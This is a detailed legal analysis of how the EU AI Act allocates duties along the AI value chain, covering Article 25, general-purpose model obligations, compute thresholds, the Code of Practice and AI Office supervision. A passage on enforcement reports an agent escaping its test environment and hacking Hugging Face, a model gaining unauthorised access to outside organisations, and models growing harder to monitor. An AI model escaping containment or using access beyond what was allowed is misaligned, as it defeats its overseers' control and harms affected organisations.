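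Amazon and Microsoft, which sell AI models and cloud services, were among the CERRE members that supported the paper, though the authors take sole responsibility for it. The main proposal would give such companies more duties after sale, so it does not obviously serve their interests. Other parts are more lenient toward them. The paper would leave the incident database to industry at first, and it warns that unclear duties may deter suppliers from offering components for high-risk systems.

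A more limited reform would be to require model providers to tell their customers before they change a model and whenever they learn of a serious incident. Authorities could enforce this more easily, because they could check whether a company had sent the notice. Meyers and colleagues worry that detailed lists of duties soon go out of date. They give the example of cloud platforms that host other companies' models, because the Act has no clear role for these platforms. But they accept that the law may still give particular companies specific duties, so legislators could adopt the notice requirement without waiting for agreement on the general principle.

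## When another company becomes the provider

After a provider releases an AI system, other firms can sell it under a new name, retrain it, or use it for something the provider never planned. Article 25 sets out when such a firm takes over the provider's duties and what the original provider then owes it. Like the other high-risk rules, the article does not apply to hiring until December 2027.

### Three ways to become the provider

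Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use. A consultancy does this if it sells firm B's CV-ranking tool under its own logo.
2. It substantially modifies such a system, and the system stays high-risk. Employer C might do this by retraining B's tool on C's own past hiring decisions, if B's assessment had not planned for that.
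3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk. C would do this by ranking applicants with software that its maker supplies only for drafting emails.

The rule on changed purposes expressly covers general-purpose systems such as chatbots. Edwards welcomed an early version of it in the Council's draft because the duties would apply to a company that put a general system to a high-risk use, even if the company had not substantially modified it. Edwards feared that under the Commission's earlier draft, companies that bought a system off the shelf would not think of themselves as modifying anything.

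The rebranding rule allows contracts that allocate the obligations differently. The consultancy could agree with B that B will keep testing the tool and updating its documents. Article 25 does not specify whether such a contract also changes which firm an authority can fine, so the consultancy would be unwise to rely on one to avoid a fine. The rules on modification and changed purposes do not mention such contracts.

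Article 25(3) adds a rule for regulated products. If a manufacturer sells a lift with a high-risk AI safety component under its own name, the manufacturer is the provider of that component, even if a supplier developed it. The Commission may limit how Article 25 applies to AI in regulated products where the law on that product protects people at least as well. The European Union's 2026 amendments require the Commission to set out the details by 2 August 2027.

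It is not always clear who has changed a system's purpose. Suppose a recruiter pastes CVs into an office chatbot although C forbids it. C could argue that it never authorised this use and has changed nothing. This argument is weak if C's managers know about the practice and let it continue.

Article 25 is harder to apply when a supplier updates its model. If laboratory A replaces the language model behind B's high-risk tool, the new model may substantially modify the tool. Read literally, Article 25 would then make A the tool's provider, because A is a third party that has modified a high-risk system. The same would be true of every other high-risk tool that the update substantially modified, including tools A did not know about. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended this, and elsewhere Article 25 treats a firm in A's position as a supplier. The more sensible reading is that B remains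 the provider and needs A to warn it about updates, but the text does not settle the point.

### What the first provider still owes

Once another firm becomes the provider, the first provider is no longer the provider "of that specific AI system". If the consultancy rebrands fifty copies of B's tool, B is still the provider of the copies B sells under its own name. What counts as a specific system is less clear for online software, because the same program on the same server may be C's high-risk system and another customer's email assistant.

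Under the 2021 draft, a first provider whose system someone else had modified or repurposed simply dropped out. The 2024 Act required it to cooperate closely with the new provider, supply the necessary information, and give the technical access and other help that the new provider could reasonably expect. The European Union's 2026 amendments keep this general duty and add that, where relevant, it includes three things:

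- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess whether the system meets a provider's obligations
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

Suppose C becomes the provider of B's tool by retraining it. C can learn from B's documents which tests B ran and on what data. If B knows that the tool misreads two-column CVs, B must tell C. B might also give C a test account to submit thousands of invented CVs, in pairs that differ only in the applicant's name. If "Anna" regularly ranks below "Jan", C has found a bias without seeing B's code.

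B only has to report failures it knows about, so it will have little to report if it has done little testing. This makes the right to test more valuable than the right to be told. The amendments don't define "targeted", but it seems to mean access for particular tests rather than free use of the code and data. Article 25 also sets no deadline for B's help and does not specify whether B may charge for it.

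It does not clearly oblige B to repair anything either. The 2026 wording improves access to information, but Edwards had also complained that buyers could not force suppliers to make changes. It is uncertain whether "other assistance" could include correcting a fault, so a new provider that needs a correction would do better to have a contract that requires it.

### How the 2026 wording came about

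The list of documents, known faults and test access came from Parliament. The Commission proposed no change to Article 25 in November 2025, and the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2026), which explains the Council Presidency's first compromise text article by article, lists no change to it either. Parliament added its version to its negotiating position, which the plenary adopted in March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. That vote was on the whole package, so it is weak evidence of support for this change.

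The European Union's negotiating table of 8 May 2026 sets the institutions' texts side by side. Neither the Commission nor the Council had a text of its own for Article 25, so the negotiators worked from Parliament's and made it narrower in several places:

| | 2024 Act | Parliament's position | 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must help the new provider | The first provider | The first provider, and makers of general-purpose models that are part of high-risk systems | The first provider |
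| Documents | "Necessary information" | Enough to assess compliance with a provider's obligations | The same, where relevant |
| Known faults | Not mentioned separately | Those that could affect high-risk uses | Known limitations and failure modes, where relevant |
| Technical access | What the new provider can reasonably expect | Also "reasonable" access for testing and validation | Also "targeted" access, including for testing and validation |
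| What a first provider avoids by ruling out high-risk use | Handing over documentation | Handing over documentation | Cooperating and handing over documentation |

The biggest loss for critics of the Act is in the first row. Parliament would have given a firm like A the same duty to help as a first provider, even if A supplied only the model. The negotiating table gives no reason for removing this duty, but one may be that the Act already requires model makers to inform the companies that build on their models.

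The change does not seem to have caused a political dispute. The Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), dated 17 April, lists five topics for ministers' representatives and Parliament to settle at their next meeting. They include sexual deepfakes and the powers of the AI Office, but not Article 25. By then, officials had provisionally agreed on most of the rest of the law, probably including this wording.

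Parliament's position before the final negotiations included the first provider's duty to help, but the new wording on contracts with suppliers appears only in the final agreement. The law firm A&O Shearman was therefore only partly right when it told clients, in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that none of the changes to Article 25 had been in any institution's position before those negotiations.

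### An employer repurposes a chatbot

Suppose A also sells a finished chatbot, which C uses for writing job adverts. The chatbot is not high-risk when A supplies it. In 2028, C starts using it to rank applicants, and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The table shows how the duties change:

| Task | C only writes adverts | C ranks applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks and test for bias in hiring | Nobody | C |
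| Prepare the technical file, assess conformity, affix the CE mark and register the system | Nobody | C |
| Monitor the system and report serious incidents | Nobody | C |
| Arrange human oversight and tell D about the system | Nobody | C |
| Give C documents, known faults and access for tests | Nobody | A, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk use |
| Fulfil the duties that apply to the model itself | A | A |

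"Nobody" here means that nobody has obligations under the high-risk rules or Article 25, although other laws may impose some. Equality law, for instance, applies to C's hiring whatever software C uses.

C would have to finish the assessment before it ranked its first real applicant. If it pasted in 200 CVs without doing so, it would breach a provider's duties and an authority could fine it, though many employers that do this will not know that they have become providers.

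A can avoid helping C. The cooperation duty does not apply if the first provider "has clearly specified" that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. The 2024 version expressly released such a provider only from the obligation to hand over documentation, which left some doubt about testing and other help. The 2026 version also releases it from the obligation to cooperate, so A clearly owes C neither documentation nor other help.

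The exception is oddly drafted in both versions. It says that "this paragraph" does not apply, but the same paragraph contains the rule that the first provider stops being the provider. Read literally, the exception would keep a firm that forbade high-risk use responsible for that use and release a firm that said nothing. It almost certainly covers only cooperation and documents, because the rest of the sentence mentions nothing else.

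The exception has a surprising effect when combined with the Commission's draft guidelines on classification. Under that draft, a general chatbot is high-risk from the start if its provider does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. There are then two likely outcomes for A:

- A has not consistently excluded hiring. C does not change the chatbot's purpose by ranking CVs, so A is still the provider and has all of a provider's duties.
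- A has consistently excluded all high-risk uses. C becomes the provider, but A's exclusion almost certainly also releases it from helping C.

For general chatbots, A usually has either all of a provider's duties or none, so the duty to help a new provider will rarely matter. It matters more for specialised software. For example, if the maker of a program that sorts customers' letters by urgency has never mentioned other uses, and C adapts the program to sort job applications, C becomes the provider and the maker has to help. The duty also matters when someone rebrands or modifies a tool that is already high-risk, such as B's CV-ranking tool. B could hardly avoid this duty by forbidding others to turn the tool into a high-risk system, because it already is one.

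The exception is defensible. If A has told everyone not to use its chatbot for hiring, it seems unfair that C can ignore this and then demand A's documents and engineers. The rule may also protect applicants by discouraging the misuse, since a sensible employer that cannot assess a chatbot would buy a tool designed for recruitment instead.

This works only if employers know the rule and authorities enforce it. Otherwise, D is ranked by a system that nobody has tested and that its new provider lacks the means to test. The case for releasing A is weakest when A can see that thousands of customers ignore its exclusion and still charges them subscription fees.

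### Written agreements with suppliers

Unlike C, B builds a new tool with A's model rather than repurposing a finished system of A's. B is therefore the tool's provider from the beginning, so Article 25(4) applies between A and B instead of the first provider's duty to help.

The Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and each firm that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The help a supplier must offer depends on the generally acknowledged state of the art.

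The 2024 version did not list AI models, although its wording on open-source software implied that it covered them. The European Union's 2026 amendments added the words "AI model", which made it clear that model makers must at least sign an agreement. Negotiators dropped Parliament's plan to make them help in the same way as first providers.

A useful agreement between A and B might cover these points:

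- how well the model handles CVs in each language that B supports
- which biases A has tested for, and with what results
- how much notice A gives of an update, and how long the old version stays available
- whom B should contact about a fault, and how soon A must reply

None of these terms is in the Act, so B has to obtain them from A. Article 25 does not oblige A to negotiate with each customer, and A may offer everyone the same standard terms. B could argue that terms do not meet the legal standard if they leave it unable to complete its conformity assessment. But if A refuses to improve them, B may have to find another model or give up the product. Authorities can now fine firms for failing to cooperate under these rules, which gives B a better argument than it had in 2024.

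A&O Shearman points out that the rules affect arrangements within a corporate group as well as those with outside suppliers. If A and B belonged to the same group, they would still have to put in writing what A must provide.

Article 25(4) exempts firms and volunteers that publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence. If B uses an open-source program to extract text from PDF files, the program's developers do not have to sign an agreement with B. This makes sense because they may not know that B exists, and a duty to sign contracts with every user could stop people from sharing their work.

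The exemption does not cover general-purpose models. If A publishes its language model for anyone to download and B builds a tool on it, A and B still need a written agreement. A large laboratory is better able to document its work than a volunteer, and a fault in its model can spread to many tools. But a publisher cannot negotiate with thousands of strangers who download its model. It might put the necessary terms in the licence, though Article 25 does not specify whether that would be enough.

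It is less clear whether the exemption covers smaller open-source models. Suppose B uses a free model that only recognises the language of a CV. The exemption lists "components" but not models, whereas the main rule now lists both. But the exemption explicitly excludes general-purpose models, which would be unnecessary if it covered no models at all, so the small model's developers are probably exempt.

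Guidance could settle several of these points. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on how to apply Article 25, and the AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms for supplier contracts. Firms like B will need the promised guidance on compliance duties well before December 2027 to renegotiate their contracts in time.

### Should responsibility be replaced or shared?

Under Article 25, one company replaces another as the provider. Edwards wanted companies to share some responsibilities instead, and compared the draft unfavourably with data protection law, where the courts had begun to divide responsibility among several companies.

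Edwards's main example was case C-210/16, which the EU Court of Justice decided in June 2018. Wirtschaftsakademie Schleswig-Holstein, a German education company, ran a fan page on Facebook. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about the visitors. A German data protection authority ordered the company to close the page because neither the company nor Facebook had told visitors about the data collection. The company replied that Facebook alone collected the data.

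Data protection law puts most duties on the "controller", who decides why and how to process personal data. The Court found that the company and Facebook were joint controllers, even though the company never saw the personal data. The company had enabled Facebook to collect visitors' data by opening the page, and it had influenced the processing by choosing which kinds of visitor the statistics should describe. But the Court added that joint controllers need not be equally responsible, because they may take part at different stages and to different degrees.

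The General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced the law the Court was applying, requires joint controllers to agree who does what, but people can exercise their rights against any of them. If the same approach were applied to the chatbot, A could be responsible for biases in the model and C for how it uses the ranking, while D could turn to either.

This would be most useful when C repurposes a chatbot, which is where Article 25 works worst. C takes on duties it probably cannot carry out, and A, which could carry out some of them, may owe nothing. When a consultancy rebrands B's tool or C's engineers rebuild it, the new provider has chosen to take control of a product and can ask B for help, so replacing B as the provider is fairly reasonable.

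However, the case law would not necessarily cover A. A company is a joint controller only if it helps decide the purposes and means of the processing. In Fashion ID (2019), the Court held that an online shop with a Facebook "Like" button was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. If A has forbidden use for hiring, it can argue that it took no part in deciding to rank D. A rule meant to include A would need a different test, such as whether A knew about the use and could have made it safer.

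Edwards used the cases as a comparison, not as a finished proposal. Article 25 also comes closer to sharing responsibility than the 2021 draft did. The new provider answers to the authority, but the first provider and the suppliers have their own duties. The remaining criticism is that those duties have exceptions and cover information and access more clearly than repairs.

### Objections to joint responsibility

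One objection to dividing responsibility case by case is uncertainty. The German authority issued its order against the fan page in 2011, and the Court ruled almost seven years later. Case-by-case judgments can suit disputes about past conduct, but B needs to know its duties before it sells a tool. The present rules are uncertain too, as A's model updates show, but they at least identify a company for an authority to approach first. Legislators could reduce this uncertainty by listing which tasks companies share, rather than leaving the whole division to courts.

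Shared duties could also duplicate work. If A and C both had to assess the chatbot for hiring, each might test the same model for the same bias and charge its customers for the test. Some tests need repeating, because a model that treats invented CVs fairly may still be biased against C's applicants. It would be sensible for A to test what is common to all its customers and for C to test its own use. They would have to coordinate, but would not need two full conformity assessments.

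Trade secrets are a more serious concern for A. Its training methods may be worth more than any contract with C, and a new provider may also be a competitor. Article 25(5) therefore protects intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets when a first provider has to cooperate. This protection need not defeat the purpose of cooperation, since C can use the paired CVs in B's test account to measure a bias without learning how B built the tool. Finding the cause of the bias is harder, and there A's secrecy may conflict with C's needs. An independent tester bound to confidentiality could help, though Article 25 doesn't provide for one.

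Unequal bargaining power affects both the present rules and joint responsibility. After the 2018 ruling, Facebook published a standard addendum for everyone who ran a page and took on primary responsibility for the data behind the statistics. That spared page owners work they could not have done, but Facebook wrote the terms. A could also write the terms and leave C with any task A did not want. A short list of duties that A cannot contract out of would therefore help a small employer more than a general principle of joint responsibility.

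## Developers of general-purpose models

Since August 2025, Firm A, the laboratory in the hiring example, has had duties of its own as the provider of a general-purpose AI model. These duties apply even if nobody uses the model for anything high-risk. The 2021 proposal contained no comparable duties, and an early Council draft would have exempted companies like A altogether.

### Article 52a

The Commission's proposal classified AI systems by intended purpose, which suited general-purpose systems badly. To address this, Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, proposed a new Article 52a in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) of 29 November. Under the article, supplying a general-purpose system would not in itself have brought that system under the Act. The duties would have fallen on whoever used the system for a regulated purpose or built it into a product that had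 one.

In the hiring example, A would have had no obligations for its model. B would have been the provider of its CV-ranking tool, and C would have become a provider if it had ranked applicants with A's chatbot. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces the accompanying recital, under which general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". The recital's examples were image recognition, speech recognition and translation, so the exemption would have covered much ordinary commercial software.

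Later texts moved in the other direction:

| Date | Text | What a company like A would have owed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | Nothing specific to general-purpose models |
| November 2021 | Slovenian draft | Nothing, unless A itself supplied or used the system for a regulated purpose |
| May 2022 | French draft | Some of the high-risk duties, if others might use its system in a high-risk way |
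| December 2022 | Council's position | Some high-risk requirements, which the Commission would adapt later |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Risk assessment and transparency |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | Basic duties for most models and further duties for the most capable |

Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) records that the French draft deleted Article 52a. The provisional agreement, available in a searchable copy as Algolia's *Title VIIIa General-Purpose AI Models*, later reused the number for the rule on models with systemic risk, which is now Article 51. Criticism of "Article 52a" from 2022 therefore concerns the Slovenian exemption.

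### The dispute over upstream duties

Edwards thought the exemption put the duties on companies that could not fulfil them. Her example was GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. Other companies built it into translation services, analytics and automated assistants that OpenAI did not supervise or imagine, and its errors and biases could spread to all of these products.

Other critics agreed. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a US research group, published a statement with more than fifty signatories. They argued that general-purpose models carry risks of their own and that developers of these models should not escape responsibility through a standard disclaimer.

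Large suppliers wanted the duties to fall on the companies using their models. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had sent EU officials a paper in September 2022 arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. According to TIME, Microsoft and Google had also argued that the heaviest duties belonged with the companies that chose a high-risk use. This would have saved the suppliers money, but their argument was reasonable, because the company that chooses the use knows most about the people it affects.

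France, Germany and Italy also resisted. In the last weeks of the negotiations, they did not support the Council presidency's plan for foundation models, as Agence Europe's *Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise on foundation models* reports. In a joint paper that November, they proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, and that the law regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology. They worried about Europe's ability to compete, and France and Germany each had a promising young developer, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha.

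There was also a non-commercial case for the exemption. In *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, a discussion of Article 52a on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant thought the high-risk rules did not fit general-purpose systems and preferred no rules at all, since legislators could still write better ones. Another thought the article would let companies avoid assessment for the systems that most needed it. But this participant also saw an advantage in treating general-purpose systems separately, because legislators could then regulate them without burdening every other developer.

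The final Act roughly follows this approach. It gives A separate duties that depend mostly on what the model can do, rather than requiring A to assess the model for every high-risk use, such as hiring or exam marking.

### What every model provider owes

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform many different tasks. Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use an approximate test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that passes the training threshold but only plays chess or transcribes speech does not qualify, because its range of tasks is too narrow.

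A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and a token is a word or part of a word. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The model that Edwards worried about would therefore be a general-purpose model today. Under Article 53, its provider would have to:

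- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give this to the AI Office or national authorities on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to comply with the Act themselves
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission does not expect them to retrain those models if retraining is impossible.

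The documentation must stay up to date for as long as the model is in use. The guidelines treat everything that A develops from one large initial training run as the same model, so A must revise the documents when it improves the model, even if the new version has a different name.

It is usually clear who a model's provider is. If company A uploads its model to another company's online library, the provider is A, not the library. It is harder to tell when A first supplies the model to company B outside the EU and B then sells a tool containing it in the EU. A is normally still the model's provider, but if A has clearly and unequivocally excluded use of its model in the EU, B becomes the provider of both the model and the tool.

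This prevents a model from entering the EU without anyone being responsible for it, and B can avoid the problem by respecting A's exclusion. But if B ignores the exclusion, it has to document the training of a model whose internals it may never have seen. A small firm may not realise that one sentence in A's terms has this effect.

### Models with systemic risk

Developers of the most capable models, those with systemic risk, have further duties because failures of these models could affect the whole EU market or society. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, about 32 times the compute used to train GPT-3. The Commission can also designate a model below that level if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on factors such as how many businesses use it.

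A must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. A can often tell before training starts that it will reach the threshold, because it has to reserve computing power in advance. It may then argue that its model poses no systemic risk because the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission will not accept the argument that A has already made a dangerous model safe, because A must keep those protections working. The extra duties continue to apply while the Commission considers A's arguments.

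Article 55 requires providers of these models to do four things:

1. Evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it behave badly.
2. Assess and reduce systemic risks.
3. Record serious incidents and report them, with possible corrections, to the AI Office without undue delay.
4. Protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

For example, A might have experts test whether its model can help someone write malicious software, then train the model to refuse such requests and check whether people can get around the refusals. These duties continue throughout the model's lifecycle, so one assessment before release is not enough.

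Article 55 is much less certain to help D, the rejected applicant. A systemic risk can include harm to fundamental rights that spreads along the value chain, which seems to describe a biased model inside hundreds of recruitment tools. But the risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can be biased against women or older applicants too. A could therefore argue that ordinary hiring bias is not a systemic risk, however many people it affects.

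The compute threshold is easy to apply but is only a rough measure of danger; the guidelines call compute an "imperfect proxy". When a smaller model learns from a "parent" model, the guidelines also let providers leave the parent's training compute out of the smaller model's total. Developers can use this method, called distillation, to make a capable model with relatively little additional training. If that model falls below the threshold, the Commission would have to notice it and designate it.

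Providers calculate their own compute, and an estimate may be wrong by up to 30%. If a provider reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold of 10^25. A margin of error is sensible because providers have to estimate before training ends, but it means the AI Office cannot rely only on reported totals near the threshold.

### When retraining makes a firm the provider

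B may want to train A's model further on CVs. The Act does not specify when this makes B the provider of a new model. According to the European Commission, B becomes the provider only if the further training significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an approximate test, the change is significant if the further training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

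Suppose A's model has 70 billion parameters and trained on 10 trillion tokens. B retrains all of it, once, on two million CVs of about 1,000 tokens each, or two billion tokens in total:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A's original training | 6 × 70 billion × 10 trillion | 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| One third of that | 4.2 × 10^24 ÷ 3 | 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| B's retraining | 6 × 70 billion × 2 billion | 8.4 × 10^20 FLOP |

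B has used one five-thousandth of the original compute. It would need about 3.3 billion CVs to reach a third of that compute, so it does not become the provider of the model. It is still the provider of its CV-ranking tool, because that status depends on the separate rules for AI systems.

If B doesn't know how much compute A used and can't estimate it, the guidelines instead set a threshold of a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for models without systemic risk and a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk. B's compute is still only about one fortieth of the lower threshold, but that threshold is 42 times lower than the one B would have had if A had told it the figure. A firm that does a lot of retraining can therefore take on a provider's duties because its supplier didn't disclose how much compute it used.

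If B did exceed the threshold, it would have to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If A's model carried systemic risk, however, the guidelines would presume that B's version did too, and B would have to notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties. The reason the guidelines give is that A could not reasonably have foreseen the effects of so much retraining.

The Commission admits that few companies currently reach the one-third threshold, but expects the number to grow. The test spares thousands of small firms from documenting models they have barely changed. Its weakness is that it measures the amount of training but not its purpose. Teaching a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take very little compute. Because the threshold is only indicative, the Commission could still treat a firm that does this as a provider, but the firm would have had little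 warning.

B may retrain the model through A's own online service, choosing the data and starting the process while the retrained model stays on A's servers. The guidelines suggest that control of the model's parameters may be an important factor in deciding who modified it. In that case, the modifier might be A rather than B.

### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 are brief, so independent experts drew up a Code of Practice on how providers can comply. The Commission received it in July 2025 and found it adequate in August. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, is for providers whose models carry systemic risk.

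The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model. In the same chapter, signatories promise to answer requests from companies like B for necessary information within 14 days, unless circumstances are exceptional. The safety chapter has them write a framework for managing systemic risks and send the AI Office a report on each model. They must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The chapter does not require them to always assess discrimination in hiring.

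Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta refused to sign. Meta complained that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

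A company that refuses to sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that signs, but the European Commission expects it to report what it does instead, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code. The Commission also warns that such a company may receive more requests for information. With signatories, the Commission concentrates on whether they keep their promises, and it may take those promises into account when it sets a fine.

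The Code is weaker than an official European standard, because following it creates no legal presumption that a provider complies with the Act. The 2024 Act allowed the Commission to make the Code generally valid across the EU through an implementing act, but the 2026 amendments removed that power on the grounds that codes have "limited legal effect" and don't need such approval.

### Who supervises the developer

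The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through the AI Office. When negotiators agreed on these rules in December 2023, the Council of the EU's presidency said they would need more centralised supervision than the rules on AI systems. It makes sense for one office to examine a model that companies use in all 27 member states. National supervision has also been slow to start. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news service Yicai, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point by March 2026.

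Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to use four main powers against model providers:

- It can demand documents and information (Article 91).
- It can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so (Article 92).
- It can require a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93).
- The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

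For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion. For one with a turnover of €100 million, it would be €15 million, or 15% of turnover.

The AI Office also supervises some complete AI systems. The 2024 Act gave it this role where the same provider made both the model and the system. The European Union's 2026 amendments made its authority exclusive and extended it to companies in the same group, so a developer can no longer change its supervisor by selling its products through a subsidiary. In the hiring example, the division is as follows:

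| Who makes and uses the recruitment tool | Supervisor of A's model | Supervisor of the tool | Supervisor of the employer's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or its subsidiary makes it, and C uses it | AI Office | AI Office | National authority |
| A makes it and uses it to hire its own staff | AI Office | AI Office | AI Office |
| B, an independent firm, makes it, and C uses it | AI Office | National authority | National authority |

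As exceptions, specialised national authorities remain in charge of AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and of certain systems supplied by police forces, border authorities and banks. The AI Office also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, whoever developed the underlying model.

For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms during an inspection. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company cooperates. If a national authority suspects a breach, it can ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it refuses.

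These changes matter most when the developer is also the seller. If A's subsidiary sold the recruitment tool, one office could examine the model's training, the tool's design and the company's incident reports together. When an independent B sells it, the national authority has B's documents and the AI Office has A's.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. He says the requests show that the AI Office now expects providers to have their documents ready. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55.

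More than 30 providers received requests. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) describes two groups of questions, one about the safety of the most advanced models and the other about copyright and transparency. The copyright and transparency questions were aimed especially at companies that had not joined voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published a summary of their training content.

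The AI Office has also asked about two incidents from the summer of 2026. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

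Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still used for research or development before release, so a company could argue that the rules don't apply to an unreleased model in a test. The Commission could reply that providers of models with systemic risk must manage that risk throughout a model's lifecycle, which begins with its main training run. This reply is stronger if the model was already on the market or the company released it soon afterwards.

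Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any fine or ordered any company to withdraw a model under these rules.

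Four months is a short time to investigate a large company, so the absence of fines is little evidence of how strict the AI Office will be. The way it learned of the Hugging Face incident is more worrying. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company's blog post. If the office depends on companies to report their own failures, those with the most to hide will probably report the least.

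In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, two other organisations and several researchers and politicians make a similar point. According to Uuk's summary, they argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the means to check claims about compute and test results. The AI Office already has the legal power to test models, so they are mainly asking for the staff and equipment to use it. The EU's 2026 amendments require the AI Office to have adequate resources but set no budget or number of staff.

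### Duties below the systemic-risk threshold

Most general-purpose models are trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Their providers have to document the model, but Article 53 does not require them to test it for particular harms, reduce risks or report incidents. GPT-3 would be in this group. If its provider had accurately documented that it had never tested the model for bias, it would have a good argument that it had complied with the documentation duty.

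Some of this is reasonable, because a university spin-off that trains a small model to summarise Portuguese news could not afford the tests that a leading laboratory runs on a model that might help someone attack a power grid. If B later builds the small model into its CV-ranking tool, B must still test the tool for bias, but Article 53 does not require the model's developer to correct any bias B finds.

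Legislators could fill the gap by requiring all providers whose models other companies use commercially to test for a few common biases, publish the results and respond when a customer reports a serious fault. This would cost much less than a full Article 55 assessment. It could still discourage small developers from offering their models to others, so legislators would need to keep the list of tests short.

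### Open-source models

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or prepare information for companies that build on the model. Those outside the EU do not need a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk.

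The exemption originated in the last days of the negotiations. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dated 6 December, would have exempted open models from the Act, except for a few duties, if their developers published the parameters and explained the architecture and use.

The argument for the exemption, that a developer has less need to describe an open model because anyone can examine it, is only partly convincing. B can test a downloaded model as much as it likes and retrain it without asking anyone, which is more than it could do with a closed one. But the model's parameters are billions of numbers that reveal little about its training data. If that data contained few CVs from women engineers, B could discover the effect by testing the model but could not look up the cause.

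The European Commission interprets "open source" strictly. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research, or if companies need a separate licence once they have more than a certain number of users. A model also doesn't qualify if people can use it only on the provider's own website and the site charges for access or shows adverts. Providers may sell optional support. These conditions stop a company from calling its model open to avoid the paperwork while keeping commercial control of it.

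For high-risk tools, the rule on supplier contracts partly offsets the exemption. B could be entitled to a written agreement with the developer of an open-source model, even though Article 53 does not require that developer to prepare information for B. The Act does not specify how the two rules interact.

### Can downstream firms use the information?

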